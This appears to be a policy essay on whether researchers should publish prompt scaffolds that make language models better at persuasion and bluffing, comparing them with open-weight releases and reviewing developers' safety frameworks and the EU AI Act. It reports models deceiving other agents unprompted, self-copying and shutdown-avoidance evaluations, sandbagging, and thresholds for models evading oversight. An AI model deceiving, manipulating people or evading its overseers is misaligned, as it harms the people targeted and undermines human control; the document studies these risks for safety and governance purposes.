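Safety evaluators try to learn what a model can do before criminals or careless customers find out. They can't learn this from the bare model, because users will add their own prompts and code. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes describes how her team wrote a little code to turn a language model into an agent, then tested whether anyone could induce it to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

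A test that omits a known scaffold may therefore underestimate what users can get from a model. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that shifts political opinions by 10 points or more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 points with the plain prompt and 10.6 with the facts prompt. An evaluator who knew only the plain prompt would report that the model didn't need the safeguards, but any user who asked it for evidence would get a model above the threshold. This threshold is hypothetical, but Open Philanthropy, which funds AI research, notes that commitments triggered by a model's capabilities depend on accurate evaluations.

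The author could give evaluators the scaffold without publishing it, by sending it privately to the main developers and government testing institutes. But she would miss university groups and small auditors she has never heard of, and nobody except the recipients could check whether the tests used it properly. A published description would reach all of them, but an evaluator who had to write his own version couldn't be sure whether a weak result came from a harmless model or a poor scaffold.

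### The argument about hidden capability

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued more broadly for sharing findings about language-model agents, including their test results, strengths and weaknesses. He was even willing to share small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results. He had helped start the evaluation project whose openness he was defending, and he acknowledged that his view was controversial.

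He argues that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to capabilities they know about. Keeping such capabilities quiet doesn't remove them. If companies spend billions on models and only millions on scaffolds, the models can do more than anyone has seen. When someone eventually invests in better scaffolds, those capabilities will appear quickly, possibly in much stronger models and with little time to prepare.

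Christiano guessed that each day of progress gained now by improving agents would slow later progress by about half a day. That trade is worthwhile if a day of preparation later is worth more than two days now. He thought it probably was, because more people would be working on the risks and they would have more realistic systems to study. He also thought scaffolds were a relatively safe way to make AI more capable, since people can read and check the steps. His wild guess was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

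Some critics expected developers to train whole agents by rewarding results, in which case the readable steps would gradually disappear and better scaffolds would have made nothing safer. Others argued that practice with today's agents teaches people how to exploit tomorrow's models, so early work might make the later jump bigger. A third objection was that the effect depends on whether people would have tried the technique anyway. Testing something that others are about to build does little harm, but inventing a better version for them may do real harm.

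For a bluffing scaffold, the last reply seems the most important. Christiano was mainly worried about AI escaping human control, which may be years away, whereas a fraudster can use a better prompt immediately. The hidden-capability argument is also mostly a reason to publish the size of an effect, because banks and governments can prepare for more persuasive models if they know how persuasive a prompt can make them, even without the prompt itself.

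Since 2023, developers have begun training models to reason before they answer, largely as the critics expected, and this builds in some of what the early scaffolds added. Companies also deploy agents widely, so scaffolding no longer looks like a neglected area with large gains still to be found. Deception is already easy to observe, since all eight frontier models in Casey and colleagues' game deceived others without being instructed to, at rates from 6% of games for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for three other models. Evaluators would therefore learn little from a paper showing that a prompted model can bluff. They would learn much more from one whose prompt made a model like GPT-5.6 Terra deceive often, or made deception more successful against people.

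### Questions an author can answer

A claim that publication "helps defenders" is easy to make, so an author should try to name them and say what they would do.

1. Who would defend? For the investment fraud, the candidates are model providers, banks, social networks and the researchers who build detectors. If she can't name a team that would change anything after reading her paper, she should assume that the defensive benefit is small.

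2. What would they defend with? A bank can hold a payment without seeing the scaffold. A provider that wants to check whether its honesty training survives the scaffold needs the wording, or something very close to it. A researcher building a detector may need transcripts more than either.

3. How soon would the defence work? In the earlier example, publication led to two extra victims over two months. A provider's defence could also protect people from fraudsters who had never seen the paper. With 1,000 attempts a month, it would prevent two losses if it lowered the success rate by just 0.2 percentage points for one month. This makes it easy for the benefit to exceed the harm if someone acts, but a defence that takes a year to build may arrive long after the scaffold is common knowledge.

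4. Would the defenders learn of the technique without publication? An email may be enough for a few large providers, and she can ask them whether they already test for it. Publication adds the defenders she can't identify, so its value depends on how many there are and whether they need more than a description.

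## Comparing a published prompt with released model weights

Most arguments for restraint in AI publishing were first made about models, and some are weaker when applied to a page of instructions. Comparing the second-order scaffold from the fraud example with a persuasion-tuned model shows which arguments still hold. A persuasion-tuned model is an open-weight model trained further on records of which messages changed people's minds, until it persuades better than the original.

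| | Published scaffold | Released weights of a persuasion-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to reproduce | An afternoon's writing | Computing, skill and data on what persuades people |
| Can the publisher recall it? | No | No |
| What the user needs | Somebody else's model | A powerful enough computer, owned or rented |
| Can a provider refuse, monitor or ban? | Yes, if the user runs it on a hosted model | No, if he runs it on his own computer |
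| Can the user remove safeguards? | Only by finding words that get round them | Yes, by further training |

Nobody can take back a published prompt scaffold or released model weights, and the scaffold is easier to copy. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing its weights, but existing copies remain and users can pass them on directly.

Publishing a scaffold, unlike releasing model weights, leaves a hosting company able to enforce its controls, though these have gaps. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can override its safeguards.

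The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see what users do with it. A service that specialises in hosting open models knows which model a customer is using and could help monitor it, but nobody can monitor a model that someone runs at home.

The safeguards trained into an open model also offer little protection. According to the framework, training the model on a small number of harmful examples can undo them, and an attacker can get the model to write the examples itself. A fraudster doesn't need to do this himself, because he can download a version that someone else has already altered. But the largest open models need expensive hardware and some expertise to run, which keeps them out of reach of many people working alone.

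A fraudster who runs a scaffold on a capable open model is as far beyond a provider's control as one who runs a persuasion-tuned model. The harm the scaffold can do outside anyone's control depends on the best open model the fraudster can run.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. It compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date when the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, and the gap grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher. The gap on the index was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about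 the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their strongest models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. But a comparison from December is closer to Epoch AI's figure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177.

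The gap also varies by task. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. The British and American government institutes UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran cyber tests on its predecessor, Kimi K3, and found it significantly below the latest frontier models. None of these figures measures persuasion or reasoning about other minds, where open models could be closer to the frontier or further behind it.

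If a scaffold works only on frontier models, anyone who wants to use it has to go through a provider for about four months after such a model comes out. Those months count from the model's release, not the paper's. If the model came out in January and the paper in April, an open model of similar strength may arrive in May, a month after the paper.

This delay matters more when others would soon reinvent the scaffold. Suppose they would have found it two months after she published it. If she publishes on the day the model comes out, open models won't catch up within those two months, so all the harm that publication adds comes while providers can still act. If she waits three months, half of that harm may come after providers have lost control. The delay matters less for a scaffold that others would not find for a year, because publication would go on adding harm long after open models could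 run it.

A scaffold that already works on open models has no such protection, so by this measure it is riskier to publish, even if it needs a less capable model. The author has to test directly whether her scaffold works on open models, and the result will soon be out of date. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. By the end of the year, its developer, Z.AI, had released GLM-5.3, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

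### How the open-weight framework measures a release

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.AI and published it in November 2026. Z.AI makes its money from open-weight models, so it has an interest in rules that allow their release. Still, the framework sets a stricter test than asking whether something similar already exists.

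It recommends comparing a model with existing tools and with closed models, then matching the precautions to the result. A release that exceeds the most capable closed models should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them should get standard tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them a simplified evaluation.

The framework then adjusts the comparison in two ways. Testers should measure what a skilled and well-funded attacker could make the model do by training it further. They should also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because no provider will control how people use it. A sufficiently bad result in certain areas, including large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, should suspend the release.

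The framework recommends intermediate steps between full release and suspension, and cites Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners tested the model first, wider hosted access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

For a persuasion-tuned model, the comparison would have to measure persuasiveness. A small model may be far behind frontier models in mathematics and programming yet unusually good at persuading people, like the laptop-sized model with a reward model in the 2025 political experiments. An assessor using a general index would put such a model in the lightest category.

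The institutes compared Kimi K3's cyber abilities with those of frontier models around the time of its release, when Moonshot was offering the model but had not yet published its weights. A similar test of persuasion would take longer to organise because it needs human participants. It would also have to compare the model with the open models already available, since a fraudster would otherwise use those.

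### The harm estimate for a persuasion-tuned model

The formula used earlier for the scaffold also applies to the tuned model. All the inputs are again invented, and attempts and losses stay the same.

| Input | Scaffold | Persuasion-tuned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Share that depends on the release | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Rise in success rate | 2 points | 5 points | 2.5 |
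| Loss per success | $2,000 | $2,000 | 1 |
| Reinvention time | 2 months | 18 months | 9 |
| Added harm | $4,000 | $540,000 | 135 |

Reinvention time and the share that depends on the release account for most of the ratio. Together they multiply the harm by 54, so the tuned model would cause $216,000 of harm even if it were no more persuasive than the scaffold.

The ratio of 135 depends on the assumed inputs, so the calculation shows how the argument works, not how large any real harm would be. If 10% of attempts depended on the tuned model, it raised success by 2 points, and others matched it in four months, the result would be $16,000, only four times the figure for the scaffold.

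The 18-month reinvention time is the easiest input to dispute. It makes sense if the tuned model contains something scarce, such as data from thousands of real conversations. If the model persuades well mainly because its base model is strong, other open models may soon do as well without the tuning. The estimate falls to $120,000 if the reinvention time is Epoch AI's average gap of four months, and to $240,000 if it is CAISI's eight months.

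A tuned model's released weights also become outdated as newer models improve, but a fraudster can move a scaffold to a newer model in minutes. The newer model may already reason about its target without being asked, though, in which case the scaffold wouldn't help him.

### Between a prompt and a model

Many releases fall between these two. For publication, a tuned reward model, like the one that scored possible replies in the political experiments, belongs much nearer to the persuasion-tuned model than to the prompt. If each of the 56,283 conversations used to train it lasted ten minutes and participants earned £12 an hour, their pay alone would come to about £113,000. The reward model is also a set of weights, so anyone who downloads it can keep using it.

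A dataset of successful persuasion may be more useful still. It records what the persuader wrote and how much the other person's view changed, so its owner can train a reward model, tune next year's model or look up what worked. It also goes out of date more slowly than weights. A large fraud gang may gain little because it already has records of which messages made people pay, but a newcomer has no such records. However, the human responses are the hard part to obtain. If a language model wrote both sides of every conversation, anyone with a similar prompt can generate another dataset, and the case for withholding it is about as weak as the case for withholding the prompt.

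An automated pipeline with target profiling is harder to classify. The program might collect a person's public posts, infer her worries, choose an approach, write the messages and record the replies. Each step may be easy and familiar. Profiling may not make the messages much more convincing, since tailoring added less than half a point in the political experiments. But the pipeline increases the number of attempts, because one person can run hundreds of conversations without reading them.

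Every loss from these new attempts counts in full, as with frauds inspired by an announcement. If a published pipeline led to 1,000 attempts a month and 5% succeeded, victims would lose $200,000 over two months, or 50 times the estimate for the scaffold, even though the reinvention time is the same. The profiling may matter here too if it helps the program pick people who are lonely or in debt. A test on randomly recruited volunteers would not detect that effect.

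### Meta's Cicero

Meta had to decide about a mixture of this kind in 2022. Its program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and can break any promise they make. Meta (2022) reported that Cicero scored more than double the average of its human opponents in 40 online games. Cicero combines a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with a planning program that predicts what the other players will do and what they expect Cicero to do. Its second-order reasoning is therefore in the planning program rather than in a prompt. Meta did not tell the human players that they had faced an AI until the experiments were over.

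The company released the parts on different terms. The table follows the project's public instructions, of which Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy.

| Part | Terms of release |
|---|---|
| Code | Public, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use |
| Model weights | Available with a password that users request by email, under a licence that forbids commercial use (CC BY-NC 4.0) |
| Human players' messages used in training | Not included |
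| Records of Cicero's own games | Public, but only with conversations whose human players agreed |

Meta made the same distinction on its website, inviting readers to download the code but to "request access to the model". It wanted other researchers to build on the work responsibly and hoped that Diplomacy could be a "safe sandbox" for studying how people and AI interact. In its shorter announcement, *CICERO* (2022), Meta also invited researchers to submit proposals for access to data.

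Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, gave privacy as the reason for withholding the human messages. Some of the nearly 13 million messages may have contained personal details, and a language model can reveal parts of its training data. Separately, they wrote that any manipulation by Cicero was limited to plans in a board game, but they recognised that someone could use the same technique to defraud people. They called for more research on safeguards before anyone used the technique in the real world.

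Meta's main defence was that Cicero could only play Diplomacy, which seems right for the weights. A model that discusses whether England will support an attack on Burgundy would barely raise an investment fraudster's success rate, so the estimated harm is close to zero. This holds even though Cicero was hard to reproduce. One of its sample training commands calls for 256 graphics processors, and outsiders didn't have the human messages.

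The defence is weaker for the method. Meta published a full account of how to use a plan to control a conversation, and promoted it as relevant to many real-world applications. A reader able to apply the method to teaching could also have applied it to selling worthless shares, but would have needed a different model and different data.

The password and the licence probably offered little protection either. A fraudster can ignore a ban on commercial use, and anyone who has the weights can copy them for somebody else. Kapoor and colleagues cite the release of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, a few months after Cicero, as evidence that limits on who may have a model's weights are hard to enforce.

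### Where cheapness stops being a defence

One argument for publishing is that a release does little harm if anyone could have made it in an afternoon. This works well for the idea of a second-order scaffold and fairly well for its wording. It fails when the release contains something that an afternoon's work can't produce, above all evidence about how real people responded. If an author tests 40 versions of a prompt on thousands of volunteers and publishes the most effective one, a fraudster can copy it in seconds, though he wouldn't have known which version to choose without the experiment.

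Ease of rebuilding also fails to justify a release when the work involved was deterring people. A programmer might build the profiling pipeline in a few days, and a coding model might do it faster, but a fraudster who would never have started can run a finished one immediately. The time an expert needs to rebuild it is then a poor guide to how many more people will use it after publication.

The author can test her claim that a technique is easy to reproduce. She could give a competent programmer with a coding model the general idea, but not her wording, code or data, and time how long he takes to match her results. If he needs an afternoon, withholding the details will stop only people unwilling to spend that long. If he hasn't matched them after a month, she should drop the claim, though Cicero is a reminder that something hard to copy may still be harmless.

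### A scaffold and open weights together

Assessing the two releases separately might be a mistake, because each might look acceptable alone while the combination does not. A scaffold does nothing without a model, and an open model may not reach its full capability without a good scaffold.

If providers stopped half of all fraud attempts on hosted models, a scaffold that ran only on those models would do $2,000 of harm instead of $4,000. A capable open model would bring the harm back to $4,000. But the original figure already includes that harm, because the formula assumes that nobody stops the fraudster.

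The combination might also be more persuasive than either part. Suppose the 300 monthly attempts that depend on the persuasion-tuned model all use the scaffold as well, and it raises their success rate by a further 2 points. Others would have found the scaffold after two months, so its publication adds

300 × 2% × $2,000 × 2 = $24,000.

The total rises from $540,000 to $564,000. If the weights and the scaffold strengthened each other and the scaffold added 5 points instead of 2, the total would be $600,000. Releasing both is worse than releasing either alone, but at least 90% of the harm comes from the weights. Withholding the scaffold would prevent a small amount of added harm over two months.

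The change is larger for the scaffold's author. Her contribution has risen from $4,000 to $24,000 because someone else released a model, and an estimate she made before that release would be six times too low.

There is little evidence on whether scaffolds and tuned models strengthen each other in practice. Gains from prompts and training seemed to be additive in the political experiments, but neither those experiments nor the hide-and-seek study tested a persuasion-tuned model with a second-order scaffold on people.

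Some developers try to make their open models safe by leaving out dangerous knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a user can put removed knowledge back through a prompt, and that a model that never learned something dangerous may still use it when a user supplies it. Those findings concern hazardous knowledge in general. If they also hold for persuasion, a published scaffold could restore part of what a developer had withheld.

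This makes the objection a stronger reason for caution about weights than about prompts. Before releasing an open model, a developer should test it with the best public scaffolds and leave a margin for better ones not yet written. Under the framework, developers should repeat the tests whenever a model's tools or agent abilities change. If a later test goes badly, the developer can add safeguards to a hosted model within days, but can't add them to weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

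## Checking developers' safety frameworks and the law

Developers who test their models with outside scaffolds usually follow a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. If these frameworks or the law already limited manipulative prompts, an author would have less to decide. Developers use the word "deception" for two different concerns, which an author has to separate when reading the frameworks.

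In cases of misuse, a person uses a model to manipulate other people, as the investment fraudster does. In cases of loss of control, the model deceives the company that built it or the customer it works for, for instance by hiding a flaw in its work. A second-order scaffold could matter to both, since a model that can work out what a target believes about it might also work out what a monitor believes. But the two risks require different tests. To judge misuse, a developer needs to know how much manipulation a determined user could get from the model with any prompt. To judge loss of control, the developer also needs to know what the model does when nobody has told it to deceive, which a test that supplies a bluffing prompt can't show.

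### Google's manipulation and stealth levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, covers models built by Google DeepMind. It relies mainly on critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The level for harmful manipulation describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of its conversations with them, causing additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

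Few results about a prompt could meet that definition. A scaffold that only shifts opinions doesn't qualify, because the definition also requires a change in behaviour. A scaffold that makes people overpay for a van does change behaviour, but the stakes and scale are too small. Google doesn't attach numbers to "substantially" or "severe", so an outsider can't tell how close a published result comes to meeting the definition. In Google's study, manipulative instructions had no significant effect on what people did with their money.

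When a model reaches the level, Google applies safeguards such as safety training, monitoring and user verification. It also writes a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body has to accept the safety case before a general release.

Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for the model's weights. Level 2 comes from the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting weights against theft, and the plus adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google considers stricter measures that would seriously hold back innovation unjustified, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

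A prompt has no weights to steal, but the reasoning is still relevant to prompts. A fraud that takes weeks gives a bank or a relative time to notice. It is less clear that social defences can be trusted, since Shevlane and Dafoe argued that people can't easily give up the habits that a manipulator exploits.

When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If another company's model has reached the same level of capability with weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own is less likely to add much risk. It may lower the recommended security for a similar reason.

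Google therefore uses a fixed baseline to define its misuse levels and a moving one to help decide whether to release a model. It defines the additional harm in those levels relative to a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the manipulation level even if rival models are equally manipulative. But the release decision depends partly on those rival models, so critics could object that each release raises the baseline for the next.

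A separate threshold, the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level, covers a model's deception of its developer. It is a tracked capability level, a category Google introduced in version 3.1 for risks of significant but not severe harm. A model reaches it when it can learn enough about its own situation, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically, including the risk from its employees' use of the model. If that risk is too high, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

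A poker scaffold might show that a model can reason about an observer's beliefs, which is one component of stealth. But to reach the level, the model would have to apply that reasoning to the people and programs that oversee it.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and then listed manipulation

OpenAI has changed its approach more than Google has. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. It graded persuasion by the kind of human effort a model could replace.

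| Level in 2023 | How persuasive the model's output is |
|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI would not release a model that remained above medium risk after safeguards. It still counted tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) as part of persuasion.

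These levels would be hard to apply now. Models out-persuaded elite debaters in the 2026 experiment, which puts them above the description of medium. It is unclear whether they also match a country-wide change agent, because nobody has established how much such a person changes minds in conversation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, removed persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To track a risk, OpenAI now requires it to meet five criteria:

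- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm
- tests can measure the capability
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage
- people could not already cause it with the tools of about 2021
- its effects would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy them

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without saying which ones it failed, and that many of the problems needed systemic or societal solutions. As an example, it cited its support for labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

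The severity criterion alone would exclude the investment fraud. At $2,000 a victim, the fraudsters would have to cheat 50 million people to cause even $100 billion of damage.

Election interference is a harder case. Persuasive effects fade over several months, which suggests that many changes of opinion are reversible. But a campaign that moves voters by 2 points for a week could decide an election, and the result would stand even after their opinions changed back. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, injuries and dollars, so there is no obvious way to include a stolen election.

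In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. The company admitted that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

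*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the removal of persuasion from the framework. Oren Etzioni, who formerly led the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion might be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was troubled more generally that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their systems were approaching it.

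An unnamed AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He argued that the risk was hard to test before release and less clear-cut than helping someone build a biological weapon.

He was partly right about testing. Hackenburg and colleagues have since measured how far a conversation with a model moves opinion, and a large developer could easily afford a basic version of that experiment. Nobody can yet convert a shift of several points on an opinion scale into a probability of severe harm. That is a good reason not to set a precise threshold, but the measurement is still worth making because it would at least show whether a new model was much more persuasive than the last.

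OpenAI dropped persuasion but kept some concern with models that deceive their developers. Its 2025 framework lists "research categories", which are risks that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track. They include undermining safeguards, for example through deception, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. If a model has dangerous capabilities in a tracked category, its safeguards must also withstand any such behaviour that OpenAI has found.

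Harmful manipulation returned in a different document, OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI describes this risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate the public. None of these examples resembles fraud carried out through private messages.

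The document sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but for harmful manipulation it has only a statement that the approach is exploratory. OpenAI says it is still developing a way to assess the risk, and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

Monitoring can reveal things that a test can't, such as whether thousands of accounts are sending the same political messages. But it can't replace testing of OpenAI's open models, such as GPT-OSS-20B, because people can run them where the company can't monitor their use.

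The tiers for loss of control are more useful to someone reading a paper about bluffing. A model in the lowest tier shows basic awareness of its situation when a tester elicits it, and deceives only in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios". A model in the middle tier can reliably escape detection by several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the highest tier, even monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control.

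A model that bluffs on instructions from a scaffold would therefore be evidence for the lowest tier. The models in Casey and colleagues' room-choosing game are harder to classify. They deceived one another without being instructed to, which goes beyond the lowest tier, but the game didn't test whether they could hide anything from a developer.

OpenAI's rules may soon change again. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to develop the Preparedness Framework further, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already under way. The reasons were a cybersecurity incident and a model with critical cyber capabilities, not manipulation. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026,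 so the 2025 criteria probably still apply.

### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic also leaves the manipulation of people out of its main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026). The policy's thresholds concern known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal effects.

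Deception does appear under the threshold for misaligned systems, which covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a system make a strong argument that it won't do this. The argument could include evidence that the developer's models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage their users. This concerns manipulation the model might do on its own initiative, so the threshold doesn't cover a customer who uses the model to manipulate a third person.

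Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework. When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, it listed the risks as cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, which also describes the framework, adds harmful manipulation. The lists may differ because the announcement was about California's law, which doesn't single out manipulation, while the European code does.

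Anthropic's recommendations for future legislation follow its voluntary policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the recommendations list biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control, and automated AI research. Two leading developers have thus left manipulation out of their voluntary policies but included it in documents they wrote for regulators. This suggests that manipulation has stayed on their lists more because of regulation than because of the companies' own view of the danger.

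Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the frameworks in force in November 2025 as Meta's from July and xAI's from August of that year. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's treated dishonesty as a loss-of-control problem and required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe. Neither set a threshold for people using a model to manipulate others. Both companies have released new models since, and their current rules may differ.

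Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models separately for persuasion and manipulation and for strategic deception, then sorted them into green, yellow and red zones. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they influenced people, but in the green zone for deception. A developer that ran only one set of tests could therefore misjudge the other risk.

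The table covers only the use of a model to manipulate people.

| Document | Covered? | Threshold | Test before release | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | Yes, as exploratory | Substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, causing severe harm | Yes, with appropriate scaffolding | Safeguards, safety case and Security Level 2+ |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No | None | Not required | Usage rules and investigations of misuse |
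| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Yes, as exploratory | None | Method still in development | Mainly monitoring after release |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No | None | Not required | Usage policy |
| Meta, July 2025 | No | None | Not required | None in the framework |
| xAI, August 2025 | No | None | Not required | None in the framework |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Yes | Yellow and red lines | Yes | Rising caution by zone |

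### How a scaffold enters an official test

None of these developers regulates other people's prompts, but several promise to test their models with effective ones. In 2023, OpenAI planned to use tailored prompts and "language model programs", an early name for scaffolds, to find the worst case it knew of. Its 2025 framework goes further. The tests are meant to approximate everything an attacker could extract, so testers use the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it should also test what further training could do.

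OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, because scaffolds keep improving. Google tries to use suitable scaffolding and computing power in its tests, so that it assesses the systems people are likely to build and not just the bare model. It also warns that other groups may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than Google puts into assessing the risk, so its tests should be conservative.

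A published scaffold would be useful to these testers, but less so at OpenAI, because the company's promise to use the best scaffolds applies only to its tracked categories, and persuasion has not been one since 2025. Even a prompt that doubled a model's success at cheating people wouldn't oblige OpenAI to run any test under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's 2026 document repeats the principle of the lower bound but sets no tiers for manipulation, so there is no threshold to compare a better result with.

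Testers can include an author's scaffold if she publishes it before a model comes out, but no framework automatically requires a new test if she publishes it afterwards. Google repeats its full assessment when a new version of the model is materially more capable and that increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI reviews new or updated deployments, including changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model. An outsider's prompt doesn't automatically trigger either review, because it changes neither the model nor the terms of its release.

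Both companies can still respond. OpenAI watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests as needed, and Google may update its risk assessments with information it gathers after release. An author who wants a retest would do better to send the companies the result than to assume publication will trigger one.

A developer can also allow for prompts that nobody has written yet by leaving a safety margin. Google sets alert thresholds somewhat below its critical levels, and OpenAI says it uses appropriate margins when it accepts a risk. The size of the margin is hard to choose. One based on the gain from the facts prompt could be too small, because o3's success against Moore and colleagues' program rose about tenfold once they told it what information and preferences the program had. But a margin wide enough for a jump of that size would put almost every model over the threshold.

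### The European Union's code and its ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations has this risk. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary guide to showing compliance with some of those duties, though following it is not conclusive proof.

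According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a company that signs the code must always consider and develop scenarios for four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This was a late change. Goldman and Kahn reported that in April 2025 some members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft had made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. The final version appeared in July.

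The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, especially over several turns of conversation. This description is close to what a second-order scaffold might do, and it is broader than OpenAI's list of public campaigns. Like Google, the code treats models that deceive their developers as a separate concern, which it classes under loss of control.

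It also has rules on elicitation. Testers should at least match what realistic misusers could get out of the model, and should use scaffolds and tools like those people will use with it. A published scaffold could therefore raise the standard of testing a company has to meet, without placing any duty on the scaffold's author.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring over testing is hard to reconcile with a code that calls for evaluations of each listed risk. But its public document only summarizes the framework the company maintains under the code, so the full version may include tests that the summary leaves out.

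Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI and applies to a much wider group than the makers of large models. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that employs purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

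The investment fraudster probably meets all these conditions. A poker program doesn't, because a bluff in a game that everyone has agreed to play doesn't significantly harm anyone. The facts prompt is a less certain case. It is only a request for evidence, but it also leads to many false claims, so a lawyer could dispute whether the technique is "purposefully" deceptive and whether a change of political opinion counts as significant harm.

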